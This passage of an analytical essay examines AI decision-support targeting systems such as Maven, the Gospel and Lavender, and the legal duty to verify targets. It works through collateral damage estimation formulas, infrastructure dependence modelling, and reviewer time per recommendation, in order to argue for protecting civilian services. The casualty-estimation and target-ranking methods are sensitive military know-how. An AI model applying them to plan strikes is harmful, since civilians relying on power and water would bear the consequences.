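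Image-recognition software then searches the pictures for patterns like those in the thousands of human-labelled examples used to train it. When it finds a match, it draws a yellow box around the object and adds a label, which might be "substation", that analysts can confirm or reject. The detection services that Maxar sells to the American mapping agency mainly cover aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars (Maxar, 2025), but Reuters reported in March 2026 that Maven can also identify buildings and weapons stockpiles (*Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, The Business Standard).

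The next step is to link the label to other information, such as an intercepted radio message, a report that a radar unit has arrived, or a map of power lines. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can help with this step by taking in thousands of detections and finding patterns over time. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief confirmed that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven during the war with Iran.

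Linking is the step at which a "substation" can become a "substation that supplies the radar". The link may be based on a power line that somebody has traced, or only on two entries being a few hundred metres apart on a map. If the display shows both kinds of link the same way, the user cannot tell an established connection from a guess.

Staff must also check the substation against the no-strike list before anyone attacks it. CSIS's list of Maven's basic capabilities, obtained from Palantir's documents, includes "target management" but does not mention this check. Maven may well perform it, but public descriptions do not explain how, or what happens when the no-strike list is out of date.

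Finally, the system helps users choose a weapon and order a strike. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected object and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief using the words "left click, right click, left click" to describe how a detection becomes a proposed target.

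CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison does not show how many of the smaller team's targets were correctly classified, and an exercise cannot fully test how well a team judges whether an actual power station serves an army.

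### What is known about the Gospel

The Israeli military described the Gospel on its website in November 2023 as a system that uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly. The software recommends targets to an analyst, and the stated aim is for its recommendations to match the analyst's own identifications completely. A match shows that the software reproduces the analyst's judgment, but both could be wrong. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said earlier that year that a machine (apparently the Gospel) had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza in 2021, compared with about 50 a year previously.

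More specific claims come from the press. In November 2023 the magazine +972, citing current and former intelligence personnel, reported that the Israeli military sorted its targets in Gaza into four categories:

- tactical targets, such as rocket launchers, weapons stores and armed cells
- underground targets, mainly tunnels
- "power targets", such as residential towers, banks, universities and government offices
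- the homes of suspected militants

"Power" here refers to a show of strength, not electricity. The magazine's sources said that attacks on these buildings were meant to make civilians pressure Hamas. According to military figures the magazine cited, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets. The figures do not show how many of them the Gospel recommended.

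Israel says that it attacks only military objectives and that its staff verify targets as they would without AI. If the press account is right, however, the category is a poor basis for recommending targets, because it is defined by a type of building and an intended effect on the public, and putting pressure on civilians is not a military advantage.

### Where a legal judgment becomes a label

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, an article in the Israel Law Review, examines what this means when software proposes the target. He divides the process into three stages:

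- *Legal qualification* determines which objects, or classes of object, are lawful targets.
- *Classification* sorts particular objects into those classes.
- *Identification and location* establish that the object at a given place is the one already classified.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because a mistake at any one can lead to an attack on a civilian object. Otherwise an air force could carefully establish that one factory was a military objective, then carelessly bomb a similar civilian factory without breaking the law. This is persuasive, since the owners and workers of the bombed factory are no better off for the care taken earlier.

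Wolf finds few signs that states plan to use AI for legal qualification. Lawyers and commanders make that decision, either for an individual object or for a whole class, such as members of a particular armed group. Class-wide decisions work badly for infrastructure, because a substation is not a military objective simply because it is a substation. Lawyers could define a narrower class, such as "substations that supply an air-defence site and whose loss would disable it", but somebody would still have to find out which substations fit it.

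Software may not be able to apply the lawyers' definition directly, so a developer might replace it with something measurable, such as "substations within two kilometres of an air-defence site". This new rule is much broader, and it could enter the program without a lawyer's approval. Verification at this stage should therefore include comparing the lawyers' definition with the rule the software applies.

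Classification raises a more general form of the same problem. Wolf distinguishes *legally determinative features*, the facts that make something a lawful target, from *proxy features*, which tend to accompany those facts. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is a proxy for membership. For a substation, one determinative feature is that it currently powers a radar. Proxies might include military vehicles at the gate, a new fence, or a power line running towards a base.

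Weak proxies can provide stronger evidence when combined. +972 reported in 2024 that another Israeli system, Lavender, scored most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The clues reportedly included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. Wolf uses Lavender as an illustration without assuming that the disputed report is accurate. A similar score for buildings would combine clues about their use.

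Someone must then decide how high a score is enough. In Wolf's example, 99 percent of objects that show every proxy are real targets, but only half of the real targets show every proxy. If the attacker accepts objects that show 90 percent of the proxies, the software finds more real targets but also wrongly flags more civilian objects. The threshold therefore determines how much doubt the attacker will tolerate, which is the subject of the legal presumption that objects are civilian. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who formerly directed analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), writes that there is little military doctrine on how to handle such confidence scores. A score of 80 means an 80 percent probability only if someone has checked that about 80 in every 100 objects with that score prove to be targets.

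For this stage, Wolf first recommends measuring how often a given set of proxies produces false positives, meaning civilian objects classified as targets. If the rate is extremely high and human reviewers do not correct the errors, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack. If the rate is lower, the attacker must consider whether they could feasibly reduce it, for example with better proxies, a higher threshold or a slower method that relies on people.

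Reviewers can ask whether a recommendation looks plausible, or they can check it against information the software has not used. For a substation that powers a radar, the second check is more useful, because an engineer who knows the network may be able to say whether the radar has another supply. Looking at the same satellite image again will not show this.

The danger at the last stage is attacking the wrong place. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it mistook the building for a different one, not because it had decided that an embassy was a lawful target. A similar error could occur if a database attached the file on one substation to the coordinates of another. The attacker should check the location against an independent source before the strike. For infrastructure, confirming the location is usually easier than working out what the facility does.

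A check can be possible without being legally "feasible". On Wolf's reading, an attacker may weigh the civilian harm that a check would prevent against its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. Suppose a check halves the false positives among 100 recommendations. It removes ten errors if 20 recommendations were wrong, but only half an error on average if one was wrong, so the same delay is easier to justify in the first case. Although critics may worry that this reading gives armed forces too much room to skip checks, it should generally favour more checking of infrastructure, because a power station will still be there after a delay. The main exception is a target whose military use is about to end or is about to help the enemy carry out an attack.

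### Why a substation is harder than a tank

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a target, which soldiers confirmed was a decommissioned tank. The system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. Image recognition suits this kind of task because a working enemy tank is a military objective by nature, so recognizing it largely settles its legal status.

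The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, writes that machine learning can help sort large amounts of data "if definable signatures exist", meaning patterns that reliably indicate what the analyst is looking for. A substation has a recognizable shape, but its military use often has no visible signature, so recognizing the substation does very little to establish whether it is a lawful target.

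Pierson points out that targeting requires finer labels than general analysis, for which it may be enough to identify a vehicle as a tank without specifying whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Better cameras can help distinguish the two models, but no image shows which customers are drawing current from a substation when it is taken.

Other data can help, such as intercepted messages that may mention a power cut at the radar site, or a model of the network that may show which lines could supply it. Software is well suited to comparing thousands of such records. But much of this evidence is indirect and can mislead, since soldiers parked outside a waterworks, for example, may be using it, guarding it or queuing for water.

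Even proof that the military uses the substation would not establish that attacking it offers a definite military advantage. That depends on the radar's generators, the alternative power lines and the attacker's plans. An object detector that analyzes only the substation cannot assess these factors, but a label such as "military use: yes" could easily suggest that it had.

### An example with 10,000 objects

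Even a detector that performs well in tests can produce mostly wrong recommendations when few of the objects it examines have a military use. Suppose an air force uses software to examine 10,000 civilian-looking facilities, such as substations, pumping stations, warehouses and telephone exchanges, and 200 of them have a military use. The software correctly flags 180 of those 200 (90 percent) and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800 (5 percent).

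It therefore flags 670 facilities, 180 correctly and 490 wrongly. About 73 percent of its recommendations are wrong, and it misses 20 facilities that do have a military use.

The software classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 facilities correctly, so its developer could truthfully describe it as 95 percent accurate. A program that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate. For people who live near a flagged waterworks, the important figure is the share of flagged facilities that were flagged incorrectly, which neither percentage measures.

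The result changes with the threshold, the region and any further checks:

| Situation | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Military uses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 180 | 490 | 73% | 20 |
| Stricter threshold: finds 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 120 | 98 | 45% | 80 |
| Original detector, but 2,000 facilities have a military use | 1,800 | 400 | 18% | 200 |
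| Original detector, then a second, independent check with the same error rates | 162 | About 25 | 13% | 38 |

As the third row shows, the same detector would look far more reliable on a sample in which military facilities are common than in an ordinary region, so a developer should not test such software on that kind of sample. A second check helps, as the last row shows, but only if its errors are independent of the detector's. Two programs trained on the same mistaken labels may both flag the same waterworks, and their agreement then adds little evidence.

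The 180 correctly flagged facilities are not all lawful targets either. If destroying a third of them would bring no definite military advantage, for example because the army has backup supplies, only 120 of the original 670 recommendations could be military objectives. The attacker would still have to consider precautions and proportionality for each one.

The software still works well as a search tool. It has reduced 10,000 facilities to 670 that deserve a closer look, while keeping most of the ones that matter. It becomes dangerous when people treat its output as a target list.

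### Published accuracy figures

Real figures for Maven are patchy, and most describe early versions. In Somalia in 2017, its first software examined each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, as Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. It also mistook clouds for school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book. The main published results come from that review, from another by Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, and from Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026):

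| Setting | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia | Detections that were wrong | More than half | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | "Success rate" | 70%, falling to 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Early tests | Tanks identified correctly | Maven 60%, human analysts 84% | Just Security |
| Early tests in snow | Maven's accuracy | 30% | Just Security |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Wrong detections per square kilometre | 10 | *Point, click, destroy* |

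Image recognition has improved greatly since the early percentages were measured, so they don't indicate Maven's accuracy today, but they show how much performance can depend on the setting. Models that did well against the dusty ground of Afghanistan did badly against green jungle, and in Ukraine the software performed poorly with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. A detector trained on one country's power stations could likewise do badly in a country that builds them differently.

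The Ukrainian figure is probably the most worrying for searches of large areas. At ten wrong detections per square kilometre, searching a city of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 wrong detections. Such errors did not necessarily lead to attacks, because people reviewed the results before passing locations to Ukraine.

Recent official claims are more favourable but less precise. NGA took over Maven's image analysis in 2023. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated web page, it claims the project has improved its models "to meet or exceed human" performance in detection, classification and tracking, but it gives no error rates or test conditions. NGA has also started a pilot scheme to accredit such models, which could eventually produce better evidence.

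An accuracy percentage is of little use unless its publisher explains what it is a percentage of. +972's sources said Lavender was 90 percent accurate, based on a check of several hundred people it had flagged, which means about one flag in ten was wrong. The detector in the example above finds 90 percent of real military facilities, but nearly three in four of its flags are wrong.

All these figures concern people or objects such as tanks, and none measures how often software wrongly identifies a power station or waterworks as having a military use. Just Security argues that tests of systems used to develop targets should cover how well they identify civilians, civilian objects and protected infrastructure. Such tests might also show benefits, such as faster detection of civilians. Manson describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that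 was about to strike. When the Maven team ran its software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

### Old records and learned labels

Data for infrastructure targeting can go out of date, for instance when an army moves the radar that a substation used to supply. Software that combines 179 sources may make this harder to notice if it shows a new satellite image and a two-year-old report together under one recent date. The new image confirms only that the substation still exists, not that it still supplies the radar. Recent reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

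A model can also become outdated. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as an enemy modifies and disguises its equipment. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval procedures can prevent a model from being updated after the military buys it. War also changes the data on power networks, because engineers reroute supplies, bring in mobile generators and build protective walls around transformers. Software that searches for changes could flag repair work as suspicious new activity, and a model trained in peacetime might associate the new walls with military sites.

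Training labels also carry over analysts' earlier judgments. NGA wants to convert more of its analysts' structured observations into labels and feed more of their corrections back to the models. This should help with objects that an analyst can identify by sight. But if an analyst guessed that a pumping station served a barracks, the label may record the guess as fact. Recording the basis for each judgment would reduce this problem. Pierson also stresses negative examples, in which the object sought is absent. For infrastructure, these should include facilities near military sites that turned out to serve only civilians, because models that rely on proxies are most likely to misclassify them.

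### Ranking by military value alone

Once software has flagged several hundred facilities, planners must decide which to examine or attack first. Public demonstrations of Maven show how it ranks weapons for a strike, but the formulas that armed forces use to rank targets are mostly secret. A developer could easily build a score from the factors that analysts should assess under American doctrine, such as repair time and spare capacity.

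Such a score would not be neutral towards civilians, even though it contained no information about them. It would tend to rank highly those substations with many customers, no spare transformers and long repair times, and losing them would also tend to cause the longest and widest power cuts.

Suppose two of the flagged substations lie on the only line that supplies an enemy radar, so disabling either would shut the radar down. The northern one also powers a hospital and the city's water pumps, and would take three months to repair. The southern one also supplies a few warehouses and would take three days. A formula that scores targets higher the longer they take to repair would rank the northern substation first. If the air force needs the radar off for only one night, the extra weeks without power give it no military advantage.

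When an attacker can choose between several military objectives to obtain a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) of the Protocol requires it to select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilian lives and civilian objects least. To apply this rule, a planner needs to know about both substations and whom they supply. If the software shows only the top of the list, the planner may never learn that the southern substation was an option. The software therefore needs to show the alternatives and their civilian customers alongside the military score, before anyone begins a detailed harm estimate for the top-ranked target.

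## How software estimates harm to civilian services

Collateral damage estimation, the usual forecast of civilian harm before a strike, starts with how far a weapon's blast and fragments reach and who is likely to be within that distance. This works for a strike on an arms depot next to a house, but it is much less useful for a strike on an electrical substation, where the worst harm may come days later, when pumps without power stop supplying water to the other side of the city.

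### The conventional estimate, step by step

The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American method in detail. A July 2024 edition has replaced it and may differ in places. Analysts still learn the same five levels of analysis, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). NATO, Canadian, French, Australian and Dutch schools teach the same course.

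The method rests on five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within the weapon's reach?
3. Would a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

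To answer the second question, the analyst looks up the weapon's *collateral effects radius*, the distance within which it poses more than a set risk to people or buildings. Drawing that distance around the target gives the *collateral hazard area*. If the area contains no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis usually stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which makes more specific assumptions about the attack:

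| Level | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the American arsenal, so the area is at its largest |
| 2 | A precision-guided weapon, with no particular warhead chosen |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuze |
| 4 | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target, with the strength of nearby buildings taken into account |
| 5 | The weapon already chosen, with an estimate of civilian casualties |

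At the first three levels, "low" risk means that an unprotected person standing at the edge of the area has less than a 10 percent chance of serious wounds.

Dual-use targets always require Level 5, because civilians may be working inside. The analyst calculates:

*casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For a dual-use target it is 1, so the method counts everyone in the affected part of the building as a casualty. If half of an electricity company's 20,000-square-foot control building is within the weapon's radius, and the building holds two people per 1,000 square feet during the day, the estimate is 10 × 2 × 1, or 20 casualties. If a tenth as many people work at night, the night-time estimate is two.

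Under the 2015 rules, the analyst compared these figures with a cut-off set for the operation. With a cut-off of five, this attack would be "high" by day and "low" by night, so the analyst would mark it "night attack only". If every estimate exceeded the cut-off, the decision normally went to a higher authority. The Pentagon had reportedly dropped the casualty cut-off from its doctrine by 2018.

The Joint Staff warns commanders not to treat the estimate as a precise casualty count. The method leaves out unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presents collateral damage estimation as a decision aid, not a restrictive framework.

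### Why a blast radius misses the loss of a service

A strike on a substation can cut power to buildings the substation supplies, however far they are from the explosion. A hospital 30 kilometres away may lose power while a house across the street from the substation, connected to a different line, keeps it. The circles an analyst draws around the target to estimate blast damage would not include the hospital.

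Under the 2015 instruction, major power lines that serve civilians are protected objects, and analysts must try to keep them out of the weapon's reach. If they cannot, and nothing else civilian is nearby, the estimate is still "low", whether the line serves ten farms or a whole city.

Level 1 does include a broader question about whether the attack would have widespread, long-term or severe effects on civilian health. Read literally, that covers a month without clean water. But the instruction's examples are floods, uncontrollable fires and releases of toxic or radioactive material, and the specialist agencies involved study contamination, plumes and flooding. The instruction contains no procedure for estimating what happens when a pumping station loses power.

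An annex on cyberattacks and similar operations warns that networks with both military and civilian users create a risk of "cascading collateral effects", and that the number of links between two systems may matter more than the distance between them. Both points apply equally to bombing a substation. In 2015, however, the Joint Staff had no joint method for estimating such effects even in cyberspace. The Joint Targeting School's 40-hour course for 2026 has no lesson specifically on the loss of civilian services, although instructors may cover it under "additional considerations".

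Newer software can also miss harm to distant services that depend on a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches within a chosen distance of a proposed target. It always checks the no-strike list, and users can add other data, such as phone locations and recent photographs. These data could reveal a school that the list omits, but not a distant waterworks that depends on the target, unless someone had recorded the connection.

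### How models of dependence work

Engineers and disaster planners already model how civilian services depend on one another. They represent substations, pumps, hospitals and telephone masts as points in a network, and record what each one needs to work. When the user marks one point as failed, the program finds every facility that loses a necessary supply, checks what depends on those facilities, and continues until the failures stop spreading. It then estimates how many people have lost each service.

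Besides the map of connections, the model needs data on alternative supply routes, generators and their fuel, stored water, repair times, and how many people each facility serves. Some of this data changes daily, especially in wartime.

*Dependent Infrastructure Service Disruption Mapping (DISruptionMap)* (2024) illustrates the calculation with a flood model. The model treats a hospital's power supply as an "or" condition: the hospital has power if either the grid connection or the backup generator works. In one example, the local transformer station has a 14 percent chance of failing and the generator a 75 percent chance. The hospital loses power only if both fail, a probability of 0.14 × 0.75, or about 10 percent.

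Emergency care is an "and" condition, because a hospital needs power, passable roads and usable buildings to provide it. When the model includes all three, the chance that the same hospital can provide emergency care falls to 23 percent. A second hospital is certain to have power but has no chance of providing emergency care, because floodwater cuts off every road to it. A planner who checked only for generators would overestimate both hospitals' ability to provide emergency care.

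Electricity and communications depend on each other, because grid operators use communications networks to monitor and control their equipment and telephone masts need power from the grid. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that models based only on a network's layout can mislead, because failures also spread through the way operators run the system. In its model, facilities can work fully, at reduced capacity or not at all. Partial operation matters for water supply, since a pump may still run but deliver too little pressure to reach upper floors.

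Civilian services often depend heavily on electricity. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) reports that the return of power accounted for 89 percent of recovery in water systems, 93 percent in telecommunications and 77 percent in hospitals. These figures come from research on civilian disruptions, and a planner cannot assume they hold in every city.

Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks (2024), in *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions*, simulated 700 past floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries. Knock-on failures caused between 64 and 89 percent of the service disruptions. In nearly three out of four events, people lost services outside the area the storm or flood hit. Up to ten times as many people lost a service as were physically affected. These proportions do not transfer directly to air strikes, because a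 bomb damages far fewer things at once than a cyclone, but they show how much disruption a map of physical damage can leave out.

### Tests against real disasters

Researchers test these models by simulating a past disaster and comparing the results with what happened. *A generalized natural hazard risk modelling framework for infrastructure failure cascades* did this for Hurricane Michael, which struck the United States in 2018. The model covered six kinds of infrastructure in three states and reproduced important patterns of failure. *Probabilistic Modeling of Hurricane Wind-Induced Damage in Infrastructure Systems* (2021) found a statistically significant relationship between predicted damage and power cuts in north-western Florida during the same storm.

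That relationship shows that the damage forecasts contain useful information about power cuts, but not that they are right about a particular hospital, which is what someone planning a single strike needs to know. Researchers have also tested whole models less than their parts. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely combined real outage data with models of how failures spread between power and communication networks.

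These predictions are harder to make in war than for a hurricane, because an attacker may hit the same equipment again before or after it is repaired, as Russia has done in Ukraine. Governments at war also have good reason to keep their network maps secret, and people move. An armed force could still check its predictions by recording which services failed after each strike, for how long, and who fell ill.

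### A substation and 80,000 people

Suppose a substation powers an enemy radar and the pumps that supply water to a town of 80,000 people. The town has one day of water in its tanks, and the pumps have no backup generator. Nobody works at the substation at night, and no homes or other civilian buildings are within the weapon's effects radius.

One person-day of lost supply means that one person goes without piped water for one day. If everyone uses water at the normal rate, the calculation is:

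*lost person-days = people served × (days without power − days of stored water)*

The estimated loss is zero if the stored water lasts longer than the power cut. A town of 80,000 people with one day of stored water therefore keeps its supply through a six-hour cut. In a thirty-day cut, its people go without water for 29 days, a loss of 80,000 × 29, or 2.32 million person-days. The conventional estimate is zero casualties in both cases, so a commander who saw only that figure could not tell the two attacks apart.

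The result depends heavily on the data:

| Time to restore power | No stored water | One day stored | Three days stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20,000 person-days | 0 | 0 |
| 3 days | 240,000 | 160,000 | 0 |
| 10 days | 800,000 | 720,000 | 560,000 |
| 30 days | 2.4 million | 2.32 million | 2.16 million |

The loss from a short power cut depends mainly on how much water is stored. If the database shows three days of storage but the tanks are empty, the model predicts no loss from a three-day cut, when the actual loss is 240,000 person-days. In a long cut, storage hardly matters and the loss depends mostly on repair time. An analyst who expects repairs to take three days when they take thirty will underestimate the loss by a factor of more than fourteen.

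Population figures go out of date too. If 40,000 displaced people have arrived in the town, the tanks will run dry after 16 hours, and a thirty-day cut will result in 3.52 million person-days without supply.

Showing only the most likely outcome can also mislead. Suppose engineers think there is an 80 percent chance that repairs will take three days and a 20 percent chance that they will take thirty. The most likely loss is 160,000 person-days, but the probability-weighted average is 592,000. More than three-quarters of that average comes from the thirty-day outcome, which a simple display might leave out.

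These figures measure lost water service, not deaths. Some people who lose service will have wells, and tankers may reach others. Equal totals can also represent different levels of harm. 80,000 people without water for one day and 8,000 people without it for ten both lose 80,000 person-days, but the second group is in far greater danger. To estimate illness and death from lost water, the analyst would need to know about the weather, sanitation, local diseases and the state of the hospitals.

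### Whether better models raise the legal standard

*Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026), a post on an ICRC blog, uses the example of a similar substation to argue that AI changes how the law works in practice without changing its rules. Without a model, a commander may know that a strike could cut off homes, hospitals and pumps, but not how many or for how long. That uncertainty leaves the commander a wide margin of discretion. A model that estimates the length of the power cut and its effects on each service narrows that margin, because more of the harm becomes foreseeable. In Geairon's view, the existing rules then require greater diligence.

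The argument is strongest when a force already has a suitable model and time to use it, because a commander who ignored a forecast of 29 days without water could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. It is weaker when the force has no such model, because the duty to seek reasonably available information does not clearly include a duty to buy or build new software. A government that feared closer scrutiny might prefer not to do so. Even without a model, though, a government could not plead ignorance of the basic risk after the 1991 power cuts in Iraq.

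Better records could also make commanders easier to hold to account. Geairon argues that reviewers must be able to trace how a commander interpreted and weighed the available information. For the substation, that would mean recording the repair estimate, its source and date, and the commander's reason for accepting or rejecting it.

### Whether numbers narrow judgment

Other scholars worry that numbers make commanders think less carefully, especially about harms that are hard to measure, which officials can easily come to treat as unimportant. During the Vietnam War, the American military used a computerized system to score its progress village by village, but the scores relied on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports.

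The first number a person sees can also influence later judgments, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A commander who has seen an estimate of 20 casualties may stay close to it even after learning that families are sheltering next door. Similarly, a cut-off meant to determine who approves a strike can start to look like an acceptable number of deaths. Dorsey and Bo warn of a related shift in armed forces' efforts, from avoiding civilian harm to justifying it.

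This criticism applies most strongly to the conventional estimate for infrastructure. An estimate of zero looks like a finding that the attack will harm no civilians, but it counts only harm from blast and fragments. A model of dependence corrects that error but can introduce others. For example, the figure of 2.32 million person-days leaves out missed dialysis sessions, closed schools and everything else that nobody entered into the program.

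Geairon shares much of this concern. Databases often miss improvised repairs and the informal routes by which aid reaches people, and a detailed simulation can make its users think they have more control than they do. Both sides agree that a person must make the legal judgment, and they disagree mainly about whether more figures will help or hinder that person.

How accurate a model needs to be probably depends on the question. A model can be quite rough and still help a planner choose the less harmful of two attacks. Even if the population figure in the example is wrong by half, the six-hour power cut causes no loss of water as long as the tanks hold enough for six hours, and the thirty-day cut causes an enormous loss. That comparison is very useful if the radar only needs to be off for one night. A model helps much less in deciding whether the remaining harm is excessive, a question for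 which the law gives no formula.

### A computational model for attacks on AI systems

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes a model that assesses collateral damage from attacks on an enemy's AI systems, which may share computers or data with civilian services. The model uses written rules and a structured vocabulary of targets, attacks, effects and relationships instead of learning from examples.

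One rule flags a risk of collateral damage when the target's data-quality score is 0.5 or lower and the attack is expected to cause such damage. The reasoning is that poor records make it harder to separate military data from civilian data. Under another rule, planners should consider ways to reduce the harm when its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe".

Maathuis and Cools tested the model on one invented case, a cyberattack on a military AI decision-support system that shares infrastructure with hospitals and emergency services. They set the data quality at 0.45, the probability of harm at 0.81 and the severity of harm at "severe". Both rules applied, and the model's output was to take measures to reduce the harm, such as waiting until the civilian systems could be separated.

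The test shows that the rules work as written and that a reviewer can see which values triggered them. The researchers supplied the probability and severity themselves, so the test does not show that the model can predict harm. They also did not compare its output with a real attack or test it on a power or water network. For the substation, the hard part would be determining whether 0.81 was the right probability.

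### Known military use

No armed force is publicly known to routinely use a model of dependence to protect civilian services from its own attacks. Geairon describes military tools that project the indirect effects of a strike, but acknowledges that their uses and technical settings are largely undocumented in public sources. Armed forces may have such models and keep them secret. American planners already collect repair times to judge a target's military value, and the same data could be used in such a model.

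Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could model more accurately how weapons would damage critical civilian infrastructure. She described this as a further use for the technology, not established practice.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, supports tools that help find civilians near a target, but told the magazine that such tools would not be applicable in a war with China. He expects such a war to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, including lines of communication. That pace would leave little time to model each strike from scratch. But power stations and waterworks don't move, so before a war planners could map what depends on them, then update the figures for stored water, repairs and population once it began.

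## Human review and the pace of recommendations

A forecast that a town will lose its water for 29 days can affect the decision to attack only if the person approving the attack has time to read it and authority to refuse. Armed forces that use AI decision support systems generally say that a human remains in charge. According to *JUSTICE*, only a military commander in Israel's forces can make the final decision to use force. That requirement does not establish whether the commander can check what the software recommends.

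### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a decision to attack by the standard of the reasonable commander, an imagined officer with the ordinary training and experience of the job. Even if the actual commander honestly believes a strike is proportionate, the decision may be unlawful if a normally alert and reasonably well-informed officer, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive harm. Two reasonable officers can disagree about the same substation, so the standard allows a range of decisions.

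Commanders don't trace power lines themselves, so the standard also has to cover reliance on other people's work. A commander may rely on an analyst's finding when he or she has good reason to trust it, and the same presumably holds for a program's finding. Good reasons to trust a program would include recent data and tests on similar objects. A commander who sees only the label "military use: yes" has neither of these reasons to trust it.

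Everyone who plans or decides on an attack must verify the target, and the duty to cancel continues after approval. On one reading, once an attack is under way, that duty falls on anyone with effective control over the attack, such as an officer who can recall the aircraft. If an analyst learns shortly before the strike that the enemy has moved its radar, the news has to reach that officer in time to cancel the attack.

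Neither duty specifies how long a review must take. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that a Pentagon directive reissued in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive governs the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and may not cover a program that only gives advice.

### Minutes per target

Suppose a team of six reviewers works eight hours a day, which gives it 2,880 minutes. A proper check of a substation takes one reviewer four hours, including tracing the lines, dating the evidence, asking an engineer about backup supplies and estimating the loss of water. The team can therefore check 12 substations a day. If software recommends more, the time for each one shrinks:

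| Recommendations per day | Time available for each | Reviewers needed to give each four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 hours | 6 |
| 50 | 58 minutes | 25 |
| 120 | 24 minutes | 60 |
| 500 | Under 6 minutes | 250 |

If six reviewers receive 120 recommendations a day and a proper check takes one reviewer four hours, they can check 12 a day. The other 108 would accumulate, leaving 540 waiting after five days. Checking all 120 properly would require 54 more reviewers. The team could instead spend 24 minutes on each recommendation, which is probably what happens when commanders want targets.

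Suppose a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, a four-hour check catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, a 24-minute check catches half, and reviewers approve all the correct ones. With four-hour checks, the team approves an average of nine correct targets and 0.3 wrong ones a day. With 24-minute checks, it approves 90 correct targets and 15 wrong ones a day, which is ten times as many correct targets but fifty times as many mistakes.

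Adding analysts does not help if they all have to wait for the same specialist. If one legal adviser must see all 120 files, the adviser has four minutes for each, however many analysts prepare them.

Sources disagree about how long operators spent reviewing recommendations from Israel's Lavender system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, cites reports that many operators approved them in as little as 20 seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that reports of operators having only seconds are probably incorrect. Citing the Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. If so, much of the judgment took place when someone set the confidence threshold, and reviewers would still be working with that threshold however long they spent on each file.

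In November 2026, the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organization, published *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a review of patterns of civilian harm in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine. The review concludes that AI-assisted systems generate targets faster than people can validate them, and that this replaces procedural safeguards essential to compliance with international humanitarian law. It also identifies energy infrastructure as central to the damage, because water treatment, healthcare, refrigeration, telecommunications and banking fail when it does.

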